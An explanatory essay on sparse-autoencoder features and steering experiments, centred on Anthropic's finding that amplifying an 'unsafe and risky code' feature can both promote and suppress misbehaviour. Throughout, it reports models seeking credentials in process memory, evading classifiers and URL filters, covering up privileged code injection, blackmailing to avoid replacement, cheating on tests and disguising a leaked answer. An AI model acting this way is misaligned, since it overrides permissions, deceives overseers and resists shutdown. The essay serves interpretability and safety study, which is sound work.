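# Dual-role safety features: why a feature linked to unsafe behaviour can promote misbehaviour when weakly amplified and inhibit it when strongly amplified

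## What a feature is and what it means to turn one up

A dual-role feature is a component of a language model's internal activity that tracks unsafe or rule-breaking content and that, when artificially amplified, promotes misbehaviour in some conditions and inhibits it in others. Anthropic described the pattern in April 2026 in the system card (the safety report released with a new model) for its model Claude Mythos Preview. The company uses the term "transgressive actions" for overeager, deceptive or rule-violating steps. Strongly amplifying features linked to these actions often suppressed them, but in some settings moderate amplification made them more common.

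The finding belongs to interpretability, the branch of AI research that studies what happens inside a model between its input and its output. It matters because a feature that can both promote and inhibit misbehaviour complicates an obvious plan for making a model safer, which is to find the feature named after a danger and turn it down. Understanding the evidence requires some terms, mostly from simple linear algebra.

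### The residual stream

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It represents each token as a vector, a long list of numbers, which passes through a stack of layers. Each layer computes an update from the vector and adds it back. Researchers call this vector the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the latest token's vector into probabilities for the next token, so changing the residual stream at a middle layer can change the text that follows.

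The individual numbers in the vector mean little by themselves. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) worked from the hypothesis that models represent concepts as directions in the space of possible vectors, and that a model represents more concepts than the space has dimensions by using directions that are almost at right angles to one another. Directions that are not quite at right angles overlap, so pushing along one also pushes slightly along others.

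### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small separate network that researchers train to rewrite the residual stream as a sum of a few recognisable parts. It works in two steps. The encoding step computes one number for each feature:

$$f_i(\mathbf{x}) = \mathrm{ReLU}(\mathbf{w}_i \cdot \mathbf{x} + b_i)$$

Here **x** is the residual-stream vector at one token, **w**ᵢ and *b*ᵢ are numbers that the SAE learned for feature *i*, and ReLU replaces any negative result with zero. The output *f*ᵢ is the feature's activation. The decoding step then rebuilds the vector:

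$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{b}_{\mathrm{dec}} + \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

The vector **d**ᵢ is the decoder direction of feature *i*, and the sum weights each direction by its feature's activation. If we scale the decoder directions to length one, a feature with activation 4 contributes a vector of length 4.

Training penalises the SAE for the squared distance between **x** and its reconstruction, and for the total amount of activation. The second penalty keeps most features at zero on most tokens. In the SAEs that Templeton and colleagues trained on Claude 3 Sonnet, fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, although the largest SAE had about 34 million. The reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the model's activations, leaving up to about a third unexplained. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang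 and colleagues, 2026) used the same two-step design on Alibaba's Qwen3 models, but with far smaller SAEs of roughly 16,000 or 65,000 features each. A feature therefore belongs to one particular SAE, and a different SAE on the same model will divide the same activity differently.

An SAE learns features without labels, so researchers name them afterwards. They run a large body of text through the model, collect the excerpts on which a feature is most active, and write a short description of what the excerpts have in common, or have another model write it. One feature in Claude 3 Sonnet fired most strongly on references to the Golden Gate Bridge, in several languages and in images. Templeton and colleagues had Claude 3 Opus rate how well the descriptions of four features fitted about a thousand activating excerpts each. The descriptions fitted the strongest activations well and weaker ones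 less well. The bridge feature, for example, seemed to fire faintly on other San Francisco landmarks.

### Ways to intervene

An SAE gives each feature a direction, which experimenters can use to alter the feature in several ways while the model runs. These methods differ in how they treat the feature's existing activation.

The simplest way to turn up a feature is to add a multiple of its decoder direction to the residual stream, regardless of the feature's current activation. This is steering in the narrow sense. Anthropic steered Claude Mythos Preview this way at every token position, and in some experiments at several layers. Clamping instead fixes the activation at a chosen value. Templeton and colleagues split the residual stream into the SAE's reconstruction and the leftover error, replaced one feature's activation in the reconstruction, added the error back unchanged and ran the later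 layers on the result. In *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024) clamped in the same way on Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model, and left every other feature at its natural value. An experimenter can also multiply the existing activation by some factor, or set it to zero, which researchers call ablation.

The table illustrates these with invented numbers for two tokens, one where the feature has a natural activation of 4 and one where it is inactive. The last two columns show how much of the decoder direction the feature contributes after the intervention.

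| Intervention | Change to the residual stream | Feature naturally at 4 | Feature naturally silent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add 10 | **x** + 10**d** | 14 | 10 |
| Clamp to 10 | **x** + (10 − *f*)**d** | 10 | 10 |
| Multiply by 3 | **x** + 2*f***d** | 12 | 0 |
| Set to zero | **x** − *f***d** | 0 | 0 |
| Subtract 10 | **x** − 10**d** | −6 | −10 |

Most features are inactive on most tokens, so adding 10 to a feature's activation and clamping it to 10 have nearly the same effect over most of a text. Multiplying the activation leaves an inactive feature at zero, so it can only strengthen a feature where it is already active.

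When researchers say they "suppressed" a feature, they can mean either of the bottom two rows. Setting a feature to zero makes it absent. Subtracting its direction produces a state that the feature cannot reach without intervention, such as a value of −10, because the ReLU in the encoding step never gives a negative activation. Decoder directions also overlap, so subtracting one moves the model's activations towards any that point partly the opposite way.

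Templeton and colleagues used negative clamping on a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that fired on errors in computer code. They gave the model a program with a misspelt variable and clamped the feature to minus five times its maximum observed activation. The model then predicted the output that the program would have produced without the mistake. When they added a prompt for a new line of code, the model rewrote the program correctly. We can't tell from this experiment whether setting the feature to zero would have had the same effect or none.

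### Steering strength

Steering a model requires choosing a strength as well as a direction. In *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026) write the operation as **h** ← **h** + α**v**, where **h** is the residual stream, **v** the steering vector and α the strength. In the main experiment on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic expressed strength as a fraction of the residual stream's average length at the steered layer. If that average length is 100, a strength of 0.1 adds a vector of length 10 at every token.

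Two unrelated directions in a space of thousands of dimensions are usually close to perpendicular. If the added vector is perpendicular to the residual stream, a strength of 0.1 turns the stream by about 6 degrees and makes it half a percent longer. A strength of 0.5 turns it by about 27 degrees and makes it 12% longer. Even a 6-degree turn can matter, because it turns the residual stream towards the feature's direction at every token, including tokens that have nothing to do with the feature.

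Other groups measure steering strength in other units, so a strength of 5 in one paper can't be compared with a strength of 5 in another without further information. Templeton and colleagues used multiples of a feature's maximum observed activation and mostly tried values between −10 and 10. O'Brien and colleagues reported the value to which they clamped the activation, and settled on 10 and 12. He and colleagues reported a coefficient on the decoder direction. Taimeskhanov and colleagues steered with the average activation on prompts that show a concept minus the average on prompts that lack it, instead of an SAE feature. The length of this vector varies from concept to concept, so the size of the change at α = 1 does too.

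### Added activation and natural activation

In the system card's explanation of the dual role, "at low activation" and "at high activation" refer to the strength of steering, which is the size of the vector that the experimenters added. They do not refer to natural activation, which is how active the feature is when nobody intervenes. The claim is that a small artificial push towards the feature can promote the misbehaviour and a large one can inhibit it. This does not imply that a transcript in which the feature fires weakly without intervention is more dangerous than one in which it fires strongly. Supporting that would require recording natural activations across many transcripts and comparing them with what the model did next.

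Steering a feature may not show what it does when it activates naturally. A naturally active feature contributes its vector only at the tokens that activate it, whereas steering adds the same vector at every token. The natural and steered strengths may not overlap either. Templeton and colleagues found that interesting changes in behaviour typically required values outside the range observed in natural text. They suspected this was because they changed one feature alone, when several related features tend to be active together in ordinary use. If something similar holds for Claude Mythos Preview, even a "low" steering strength could exceed any value the feature reaches without steering. Their experiments used a different model and mostly different features, so they don't establish whether this is true of Mythos Preview.

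### Reading a dose-response curve

A dose-response curve plots the rate of some behaviour against steering strength, which can be positive or negative. Zero is the unsteered model. To draw the curve, experimenters choose a situation, often a transcript cut off just before the step they want to study, and have the model continue it many times at each strength. A judge, usually another language model, marks whether the behaviour occurred in each continuation.

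In an invented example, the unsteered model takes a forbidden shortcut in 40% of continuations. Amplifying a feature at strength 0.05 raises the rate to 55%, at 0.1 the rate is back to 40%, and at 0.2 it is 5%. A dual-role feature would produce this rise and fall. An experiment can rule out the rise only at the strengths it tests. If the experimenters had tried only 0, 0.1 and 0.2, they would have seen no change followed by a drop, and would have concluded that the feature only inhibits the shortcut.

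It also needs enough continuations at each point. With 50 continuations and a true rate of 40%, the 95% margin of error is about 14 percentage points, so the rise to 55% could be mostly due to chance. With 400, the margin falls to about 5 points.

Even when a fall in the unwanted action is well measured, its cause can be unclear. The model may have identified the shortcut and refused to take it, failed to identify it, or stopped producing sensible text. Anthropic therefore plotted the rate of refusals alongside the rate of the unwanted action. Extreme steering in either direction can make the output nonsensical. In an evaluation of feature steering, Anthropic varied the steering factor from −20 to 20 and found that capabilities degraded significantly outside the range from −5 to 5 for every feature it tested. When a feature was set to a hundred times its maximum natural activation, Claude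 3 Sonnet typically produced output such as a single token repeated endlessly.

The Qwen3 experiments by He and colleagues show how the problem can distort a curve. As they increased the steering coefficient on a feature chosen for its link to refusals, the refusal rate on unsafe requests rose to a peak at about 0.3 to 0.5, then collapsed to near zero. They attributed the collapse to excessive disturbance of the model's internal representations. They counted a response as a refusal if it contained a stock phrase such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot". A garbled response would therefore count as a non-refusal, so the low refusal rate at high coefficients cannot show that the model had become willing to help.

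### What a label describes

A label such as "unsafe and risky code" summarises the text on which a feature fires, but not the effect of activating it. The two are separate because, in the two equations, whether a feature fires depends on the encoder weights **w**ᵢ, while steering uses the decoder direction **d**ᵢ, whose effect depends on all the later layers. Templeton and colleagues point out that a feature could in principle respond consistently to something and have no function.

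They also compared how active each feature was with how much the model's output changed when they ablated it, though on only two example prompts. The correlation was 0.12, so a feature's activation on those prompts was a very poor guide to its influence. O'Brien and colleagues met the same difficulty when they looked at features that were active while Phi-3 Mini refused a request for instructions on making a Molotov cocktail. Amplifying some of these features raised the refusal rate and amplifying others did not, so they had to steer with each candidate to find out which ones worked.

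Templeton and colleagues clamped the code-error feature in Claude 3 Sonnet to three times its maximum activation while the model read a correct program, and the model printed an error message for a mistake that was not there. In that test the feature behaved more like a belief that something had gone wrong than like a tendency to write faulty code, although its label could suggest either. Similarly, a feature that fires on unsafe actions could represent a belief that something unsafe is happening or a tendency to act unsafely, and its label is not enough to tell which.

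## Claude Mythos Preview and the "unsafe and risky code" feature

Anthropic found the dual role while investigating why Claude Mythos Preview sometimes took drastic steps that users had not asked for. Its researchers gathered transcripts of destructive or overeager behaviour, some from training and some from internal use of Claude Code, the company's coding tool. They looked at which features were active at each step, then steered with some of those features to see whether the behaviour changed. Their main example is a Claude Code session in which the model searched for credentials that nobody had given it.

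### The search for credentials

A user asked the model to fix a bug and push a signed commit, which is a saved set of code changes with cryptographic proof of who made it. Signing requires a secret credential, which the model's environment lacked. The model reported the problem, and the user replied, "But you did it before!"

The model then inspected the environment and file descriptors (handles to open files) of a supervisor process, a program that oversees other programs. It searched the file system for access tokens and read the source code its sandbox used to handle credentials. Finally, it tried to extract tokens from the supervisor's live memory. It did some of this through /proc, a part of the Linux file system that exposes the internal state of running programs. It suggested reading the memory with gdb and dd, tools that can attach to a running program and copy out its contents.

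The user wanted a signed commit, and the complaint implied that the model had once been able to make one. But asking for a signed commit didn't give the model permission to read secrets out of another program's memory. Anthropic presents the session as typical of a tendency to pursue users' goals by methods they may not expect or want.

### Natural activation during the search

Anthropic read the model's activations with an SAE and an activation verbalizer. It had trained the SAE on a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model. The verbalizer was an earlier version of Mythos Preview that Anthropic had trained to write a short description of the activations at a single token. A verbalizer can make up details, so Anthropic trusts a description more when the same idea recurs at several tokens.

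The table shows which features were active at which point, with no steering.

| Point in the session | Natural feature activity |
|---|---|
| First inspection of /proc | A feature for security risks and data leaks starts to fire |
| Scan of the supervisor's memory | The same feature fires more strongly |
| After each overflow error | A feature for persisting after failure fires, alongside "fallback method" and "changing approach" features |
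| Suggestion to use gdb and dd | The feature for unsafe or risky code, which has fired on and off throughout, reaches its peak |
| Partial successes | A reward-discovery feature, which fires on words such as "jackpot", grows stronger |

The verbalizer's descriptions were consistent with this. One read "attempting to extract secrets from an active Python process's memory", and another included the words "longshot" and "risky". Anthropic concluded that the model had some awareness that its actions might be unsafe or cross a boundary, but did not find clear evidence from either tool that the model knew the actions were wrong.

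The "unsafe and risky code" feature was most active when the model proposed the most intrusive step of the session, but its natural activation was not enough to stop the search. Anthropic speculated that the model's drive to accomplish the user's goal outweighed its assessment of the risk, and pointed to the features for persistence and reward. It did not report testing whether turning those features down would stop the search, so the speculation rests on the features being active at the relevant moments.

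A second Claude Code session suggests another reason a model might proceed. A safety classifier, a separate program that checks the model's actions, blocked the model from writing a dangerous permissions flag into a script. The model acknowledged that the block was appropriate, and a "policy violation" feature fired both when it first tried to include the flag and when it accepted the block. The model then planned to work around the block by leaving the flag out of the script, providing a place to insert it, and telling the user in a comment to add it at launch. Features for evasion, secrecy and policy violation fired as the model wrote the comment, although the text mentioned none of these.

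The verbalizer, however, described the model as treating the workaround as legitimate. Anthropic considered the two readings compatible because, in its view, the features tracked that the model was getting around a check but did not show that the model thought this was wrong. The classifier blocked the workaround too, and the model then wrote a clean script.

The features do seem to respond to more than the outward action. In another session, the user had told the model not to read certain database records that contained the answer to its task. While debugging something else, the model wrote an overly broad search query that returned the answer. No worrying features were active as it wrote the query, which Anthropic took as a sign of a genuine mistake. Once the answer was visible, features for cheating and for having privileged information became strongly active. The model then submitted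 the leaked figure and widened its margin of error to look less suspicious. In this case at least, the features seem to have become active when the model had something to hide.

A feature's label alone cannot show how the model regards its own conduct. *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules*, an article on the AI news site Transformer, describes an episode in which the model lacked a tool for deleting files and emptied them instead. A feature labelled "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" was active as it did so, and the article concludes that the model took an action "it perceived as shameful". Anthropic also wrote that the model represented ignoring the restriction as morally wrong. But the feature could be active because the situation resembles wrongdoing, whether or not the model has judged its own conduct.

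### Steering on the credential search

To find out what the "unsafe and risky code" feature did, Anthropic resampled the model's continuation of the credential-search transcript while steering with the feature's direction at a range of negative and positive strengths. A language model judged whether each continuation persisted with the credential search. Anthropic plotted the rates of persistence and refusal against steering strength, with 95% confidence intervals.

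Anthropic steered at an "intermediate layer", with strengths given as fractions of the residual stream's average norm there. It does not say whether this is the layer on which it trained the SAE, although that would be the natural choice for adding a decoder direction. Because the steering applied at every token, positive steering moved the model's activations towards "unsafe and risky code" on the request to fix a bug as well as on the commands that searched /proc.

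Anthropic found that steering in either direction reduced the credential search. It describes the effect of positive steering as strong suppression, but does not report in the text the rates for either curve, the number of continuations at each strength, or where it cut the transcript.

Two observations suggest that positive steering did more than damage the model's output. Anthropic writes that suppression of this kind often began at strengths well below those that made the output degraded or incoherent. Refusals also became more common as the search became rarer under positive steering. The model often flagged the task as unsafe and declined to continue, which requires coherent text.

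The experiment used an early snapshot of Mythos Preview. Anthropic believes that overly aggressive actions are much rarer and less severe in the final version. It also found that the effects of individual features often changed during post-training (the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant), so this feature may have a different effect in the released model.

### Not considering the action, and refusing it

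Under strong negative steering, the model did not consider looking in /proc and pursued the task by ordinary means, whereas under strong positive steering it often recognised a danger and refused. A judge that scored only whether the search continued would rate both as similar successes.

A refusal also ends work on what began as an ordinary request from the user, whereas the model keeps working under negative steering. But the credentials were still missing, and Anthropic doesn't report whether the model managed to push a signed commit or what it told the user if it couldn't.

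Negative and positive steering both reduced the search, but two simple accounts of the feature each explain only one of these results. If the feature only pushed the model towards risky code, positive steering should have increased the search. If it only worked as a warning, negative steering should have removed the warning and made the model bolder.

Subtracting a feature's direction is different from switching the feature off. The feature fired only periodically in this transcript, so at most tokens there was little or nothing to switch off. The result shows that moving away from this direction stopped the model from considering /proc, but not that the model would have left /proc alone if the feature had merely been inactive. Setting the feature's activation to zero could test this.

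### The unplotted settings

Only in "some other settings (not shown here)" does Anthropic report that moderate positive steering raised the rate of the misaligned action and that the model mostly refused at higher strengths. The credential search did not show this rise and fall as Anthropic increased the steering strength.

Anthropic reports in a single sentence that amplifying one of these features can make misbehaviour more likely. It does not identify the tasks or features, or say how many settings showed the increase or how large it was. There is much more evidence that amplification can suppress misbehaviour, for which Anthropic provides a plotted curve for one transcript and a description of the refusals. Anthropic also writes that strong amplification "often" suppressed the associated action across the features it studied, but does not say how many it tried.

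The word "moderate" does not refer to a fixed range of strengths. Moderate positive steering reduced the search for credentials, according to Anthropic's figure caption, but increased the misaligned action in the settings that were not plotted. The strength at which a feature changes from promoting an action to inhibiting it, if it does so at all, evidently depends on the setting.

Anthropic also makes a slightly different claim in its summary of findings, that these features facilitate transgressive behaviour in some contexts and inhibit it in others. That could be true even if the effect never reversed as steering got stronger. At every strength, a feature might promote cheating on a test and inhibit credential theft. In the unplotted settings, however, the effect reverses within a single setting as steering gets stronger. Someone repeating the work would therefore need to test several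 tasks as well as several strengths.

The plotted case may be more like the unplotted ones than it looks. If even weak negative steering lowers the rate of credential searching, and the rate changes smoothly with steering strength, then the rate is normally still rising as the strength passes through zero. Weak enough positive steering should therefore raise the rate slightly, unless the curve levels off exactly at zero. The rise could be too small to see, or could fall between two of the strengths that Anthropic tested.

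A high starting rate could also hide a rise. If the unsteered model kept searching in 98% of continuations, for example, steering could add at most two percentage points. The starting rate is plausibly high here, because Anthropic chose a transcript in which the model had searched persistently. The main difference between the credential search and the unplotted settings might then be that the unplotted settings left more room for an increase. This is a guess, and we would need the unsteered rates for all the settings to check it.

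### Anthropic's explanation

Anthropic believes the results reflect a dual role for the features. On its account, a feature such as "unsafe and risky code" encodes both the content of the transgressive action and "a negative connotation", and these have different effects as the steering gets stronger.

Weak steering makes the misaligned idea more salient, so the model is more likely to act on it. In the credential search, that would mean bringing to mind the possibility of reading another program's memory. When the steering is strong, the negative connotation engages what Anthropic calls a "guilt/refusal circuit", which competes with the action and can eventually override it. The same account could also explain negative steering, although Anthropic does not say this explicitly. If the feature helps make the idea salient, steering away from it should make the model less likely to think of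 the idea, which matches the continuations in which the model never considered /proc.

Anthropic measured the model's behaviour at different steering strengths but did not trace a path from the feature, through later layers, to the refusal. The "guilt/refusal circuit" is therefore an inference from the refusals, with some support from the feature's slight resemblance to vectors for negative emotions. Anthropic presents this explanation as a belief and calls the resemblance "consistent with" it.

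It is also unclear how the explanation applies to a model that nobody is steering. The natural activation of a feature can be put on the same scale as the steering strength:

$$s_{\mathrm{natural}} = \frac{f\,\lVert \mathbf{d} \rVert}{\text{average length of the residual stream}}$$

Here *f* is the feature's activation at a token and **d** is its decoder direction. If the feature adds a vector of length 4 to a residual stream with an average length of 100, its natural strength at that token is 0.04. Anthropic doesn't report the feature's natural strength when the model suggested gdb and dd, or at any other point, so we don't know whether it ever reaches the range where steering produced refusals.

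If the feature's activation peaked at a natural strength of 0.04 during the credential search, and refusals began at a steering strength of 0.1, the explanation would easily account for the model's failure to stop, because the warning would have been too weak. If the peak had been well above 0.1, the explanation would also need a reason why the model carried on. One possible reason is that steering applies to every token while the feature naturally activates on only some, so the same strength has a larger total effect under steering.

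### Later system cards

Anthropic has since reported more cases in which a model's activations suggested that it recognised its own misbehaviour. It has mostly used a different tool for this, a natural language autoencoder (NLA), which includes a verbalizer that describes activations in words. Anthropic's *System Card* (June 2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 describes a test in which Mythos 5 needed some figures from a public web address. Its instructions forbade direct internet access, and the sandbox rejected its first attempt to fetch the page.

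In its visible reasoning, the model described the next step as a check on whether the network was reachable, but its command split the web address into fragments that would get past the filter. The NLA described the activations at those fragments as "string concatenation trick to bypass URL filter". As in the credential search, the model appeared to represent what was irregular about its action and took it anyway. Anthropic warns that NLAs can hallucinate. It treats a description as a sign that the model associates its situation with a concept, not as proof that the model is reasoning about the concept or acting on it.

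In July, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 listed awareness of destructive or out-of-scope actions among the most common patterns found by its NLA analysis. The analysis used an early snapshot of the model and transcripts that Anthropic's monitoring had already flagged as concerning, so it cannot show how often the pattern occurs in ordinary use. In one case, the model tried to delete rows from a live database table, and a policy block stopped it. It considered either using a workaround or handing the operation back to the user, then used the workaround without asking. The NLA's descriptions from just before the model acted suggested that it believed the user had already approved, although no approval appears in the transcript.

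This case may point to another reason a model might go ahead despite recognising a risk. For the credential search, Anthropic suggested that the drive to finish the task outweighed the model's sense of danger. A model that wrongly represents the user as having agreed has less conflict to resolve, because the action would seem authorised as well as risky. The permissions-flag session was somewhat similar, since the verbalizer described the workaround as something the task legitimately required. Amplifying a feature for danger might do little to correct a mistaken belief about permission, but none of these experiments tested that.

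Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) adds a category for "awareness of wrongdoing", in which the model does something it internally represents as wrong or against the rules, sometimes getting around an enforcement control, and describes the action as routine. In another category, the model reasons at length about whether to take a harmful action although its activations suggest it has already decided to. These findings again come mostly from an early snapshot and from flagged transcripts. Anthropic did not regard any of them as a sign of significant misalignment.

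The analyses of model internals in these three cards do not repeat the April experiment. In the July and September analyses, Anthropic read activations without steering. In the June analysis, it steered Mythos 5, but in a different direction and for a different purpose. It steered the model away from representations of being graded, at strengths low enough to leave output quality almost unchanged. The model became less likely to show certain presentation habits that graders seemed to reward, such as flagging minor decisions as judgement calls. Anthropic saw no egregious increase in misaligned behaviour.

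It had also tried to measure awareness of graders with SAE features, without success, and suggested that its SAEs might lack the relevant features or that its procedure for interpreting features might be inadequate. To steer the model, it used the difference between activations on contrasting prompts, such as one stating that the assistant is writing code and another adding that it will be graded. Even a successful test of this kind would not show how an SAE feature for unsafe actions behaves when amplified.

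Anthropic did describe an experiment closer to the April one. Researchers would steer a model towards awareness of graders and look for an increase in exploitative behaviour, which would directly test whether that awareness makes the model more inclined to exploit the graders. The unplotted settings in the April card are a reason to run this test with weak steering as well as strong.

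## Anger, calm and caution: emotion vectors with unexpected effects

Anthropic did not identify the tasks or features behind the rises and falls that it left unplotted in the April system card. Five days before publishing the card, it had described a case where both were identified. As it steered an early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 more strongly with an anger vector, blackmail first became more common and then less common. Under strong steering, the model took a different harmful action rather than refusing.

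### Extracting an emotion vector

To make an emotion vector, researchers pick a concept first and then compute a direction for it, the reverse of the order for SAE features. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, began with 171 words for emotions, such as "calm" and "desperate". For each word, they had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 1,200 short stories in which a character experiences the emotion, and they recorded the model's residual stream on those stories. The vector for an emotion *e* is a difference between two averages:

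$$\mathbf{v}_e = \bar{\mathbf{h}}_e - \bar{\mathbf{h}}_{\mathrm{all}}$$

The first term is the average residual stream over the stories about that emotion, and the second is the average across all emotions. The researchers then removed the directions along which emotionally neutral text varies most.

The vectors respond to more than emotional words. In prompts where a user mentioned taking the painkiller Tylenol, raising the dose from a safe number of milligrams to a dangerous one increased activity along the "afraid" vector and reduced it along the "calm" vector.

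The residual stream's component along an emotion vector can be negative without any intervention, whereas an SAE feature's activation cannot, so subtracting an emotion vector is less artificial than subtracting a feature. Subtracting one emotion's vector can also steer the model towards another emotion, because some emotion vectors, such as those for joy and sadness, point partly in opposite directions.

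### Anger and blackmail

Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a shorter account of the same research, describes the blackmail test. The model plays Alex, an email assistant at a fictional company. It reads in the company's emails that another AI system is about to replace it, and that the chief technology officer in charge of the replacement is having an extramarital affair. It could threaten to reveal the affair unless he cancels the replacement.

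Without steering, the early snapshot chose blackmail 22% of the time in a set of such scenarios. Anthropic never released this snapshot, and the released model rarely behaves this way. Activity along the "desperate" vector spiked as the model reasoned that it had only seven minutes left and decided on blackmail. Steering with "desperate" increased blackmail, while steering with "calm" reduced it. Subtracting "calm" produced outbursts such as "IT'S BLACKMAIL OR DEATH."

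It is unclear how much of the increase came from "desperate" alone. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, by the psychologists Goldenberg and Gross (2026), reports that the rate rose to 72% when Anthropic amplified "desperate" while suppressing "calm", and fell to 0% when it did the opposite. A Russian news report, The Insider's *Anthropic обнаружила «эмоциональные векторы» в Claude и научилась управлять ими*, attributes the 72% to "desperate" alone.

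Moderate steering with the anger vector increased blackmail, but at high strengths the model exposed the affair to the entire company, which destroyed its leverage. Anthropic does not give the steering strengths or blackmail rates in its account, so the size of the increase and the strength at which it reversed are unknown.

The example below shows how misleading the blackmail rate could be on its own. All the numbers are invented except the 22%, which comes from the experiment.

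| Steering with "anger" | Blackmail | Exposes the affair outright | Either |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 3% | 25% |
| Moderate | 40% | 10% | 50% |
| Strong | 10% | 65% | 75% |

With stronger anger steering, blackmail rises and then falls, as misbehaviour would with a dual-role feature, but the total amount of harm rises throughout. In the credential search, strong steering with the "unsafe and risky code" feature often made Mythos Preview refuse, but Anthropic reports no such refusals under anger steering. To explain these results, it is enough that anger makes the model more hostile towards the officer and, past some point, less able to hold back for strategic reasons. Caution triggered by anger's negative connotations would not explain why the model told the whole company.

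Reducing activity along the "nervous" vector increased blackmail, as though the model had lost some hesitation. Desperation is also an unpleasant, intense emotion, but increasing it led to more blackmail. An emotion's unpleasantness is therefore not enough to predict whether amplifying its vector will restrain the model.

"Desperate" and "calm" had the same effects on coding tasks whose tests the model could pass only by cheating. Steering with "desperate" raised the cheating rate from 5% to 70%, according to The Insider, and steering with "calm" lowered it. In some of the "desperate" runs, the model cheated while its written reasoning stayed composed and methodical. When Anthropic subtracted "calm", the model cheated with capitalised outbursts and asked itself whether it was supposed to cheat. Someone checking the transcripts for signs of distress would have caught the runs with outbursts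 but could have missed the composed ones.

### Peaceful vectors and destructive actions

Mythos Preview showed almost the reverse of what these results suggest, which is that a calmer model is safer. In its system card, Anthropic examined destructive actions in Claude Code, meaning operations that are hard or impossible to undo and that the user had not properly authorised or had explicitly ruled out. Examples include overwriting another developer's branch, deleting files without being asked, and changing a live database when the user had only asked what was wrong with it.

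The researchers collected real transcripts of such actions from internal use, cut each one just before the destructive step, and had an earlier version of Mythos Preview continue from there. This truncate-and-resample design makes a rare action common enough to measure, and it starts the steered and unsteered continuations from the same situation. But because each transcript already contains the choices that led to the destructive step, the design can't show whether steering would have prevented those choices.

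At the cut, the model can either make a tool call (a command that acts on the user's files or systems) immediately or first reason in a thinking block. Anthropic generally found that reasoning first made a destructive action less likely, apparently because it made the model more aware of the risks. The vectors that mattered most were the ones that encouraged or discouraged this reasoning.

Steering with pleasant emotions such as "peaceful" and "relaxed" reduced deliberation and increased destructive actions. Steering with frustration or paranoia increased deliberation and reduced destructive actions. Persona vectors for "perfectionist", "cautious" and "analytical", which Anthropic obtained by contrasting activations when models acted out different personalities, had the same effect as frustration and paranoia. Anthropic found the emotion results somewhat unexpected and suggested an analogy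 with people, who ruminate more and feel less able to act when in a bad mood, while a good mood pushes them to act immediately.

Anthropic gives the direction of these effects in its text but no rates. Its chart plots the difference between positive and negative steering:

$$\Delta = r(+s) - r(-s)$$

Here *r* is the rate of destructive actions and *s* is the steering strength. This measure suits vectors that push steadily in one direction, but it can hide a dual role. If the unsteered rate were 40% and steering either way cut it to 10%, Δ would be zero and the vector would seem to have no effect. The "unsafe and risky code" feature might well have looked the same on this chart, because steering it in either direction reduced the credential search. Anthropic also screened SAE features for destructive actions, but the chart covers emotion and persona vectors.

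Anthropic also checked whether the pattern appears without steering. It compared activity just before a destructive tool call with activity just before a harmless thinking block in otherwise similar transcripts. On average, vectors for pleasant emotions were more active before the destructive calls, and vectors for unpleasant emotions and rigorous personas were less active. This makes it less likely that the steering results were caused by unnaturally large vectors. Anthropic did not report a similar check for the dual-role features.

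However, the transcripts that led to destruction were also the ones without a pause, so pleasant emotions might simply precede any quick action, even a harmless one. Comparing destructive tool calls with harmless ones would separate the effect of destructiveness from that of speed.

We also don't know how much of the steering effect depends on deliberation. A vector that makes the model more careful could lead it to think more and, separately, to choose safer commands. Anthropic could test this by steering the model while preventing it from opening a thinking block. If the "peaceful" vector still increased destructive actions, the effect would not depend entirely on deliberation.

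Training appears to have strengthened some of this caution. When Anthropic ran the same text through the trained model and the pretrained model it started from, the emotion vectors were about equally active in both, but the rigorous personas were more active after training.

In Sonnet 4.5, "calm" reduced blackmail and cheating, whereas "peaceful" and "relaxed" increased destructive actions in the other model, although the tasks also differed. One possible reason is that blackmail and cheating were responses to pressure, so relieving the pressure removed the motive, while the destructive actions mostly happened because the model didn't stop to worry about what it was doing.

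### Emotions or situations

Hiranya Peiris, a cosmologist at the University of Cambridge, thinks the mixed results point to a problem with treating these vectors as emotions. In *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?*, Peiris (2026) contrasts two hypotheses. The first is that the model has functional emotions, internal states that play a role similar to human emotions and drive its behaviour. The second is that the model represents features of its situation, such as how constrained it is, whether anyone is watching, and whether an action can be undone. Because people describe situations in emotional language, an emotion vector would then pick up part of that representation.

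Her second hypothesis concerns projections. Suppose the direction that causes cheating represents "an agent running out of options" and has a cosine similarity of 0.4 with the "desperate" vector. Adding a "desperate" vector of length 10 would then move the model's activations by 4 along that direction. This would increase cheating even though desperation itself had no effect. A situational direction at right angles to all 171 emotion vectors would not show up in emotion monitoring.

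Peiris points out that "paranoia", an unpleasant emotion, and "perfectionist", a personality trait, both made Mythos Preview deliberate more. They have little in common as feelings, but both suit a situation that calls for care. This is her most persuasive evidence, because the link to such a situation explains the shared effect. On the emotional reading, the effect must be a coincidence or have separate causes.

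Peiris's other evidence is weaker. She argues that if desperation caused the cheating in Sonnet 4.5, the model should have sounded desperate. But an internal state could affect a decision without affecting the tone of the text, as it does in people who stay calm under pressure. She also cites Mythos Preview's attempt to prove something unprovable. The "desperate" vector rose during its honest attempts and fell when it settled on a trivial trick, and the "hopeful" and "satisfied" vectors rose as it presented the incorrect proof. Peiris considers satisfaction with a wrong answer anomalous for a functional emotion, but people are often satisfied with wrong proofs, so this result fits either hypothesis.

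Peiris proposes distinguishing the hypotheses by measuring emotion vectors in episodes for which Anthropic reported only SAE features and verbalizer descriptions. In one episode, the model lacked permission to edit some files, so it found a way to inject code that would run with privileges it was not supposed to have, and designed the code to disable itself afterwards. The verbalizer described escalating excitement as the model built the exploit, then a "cleanup to avoid detection" as it hid what it had done.

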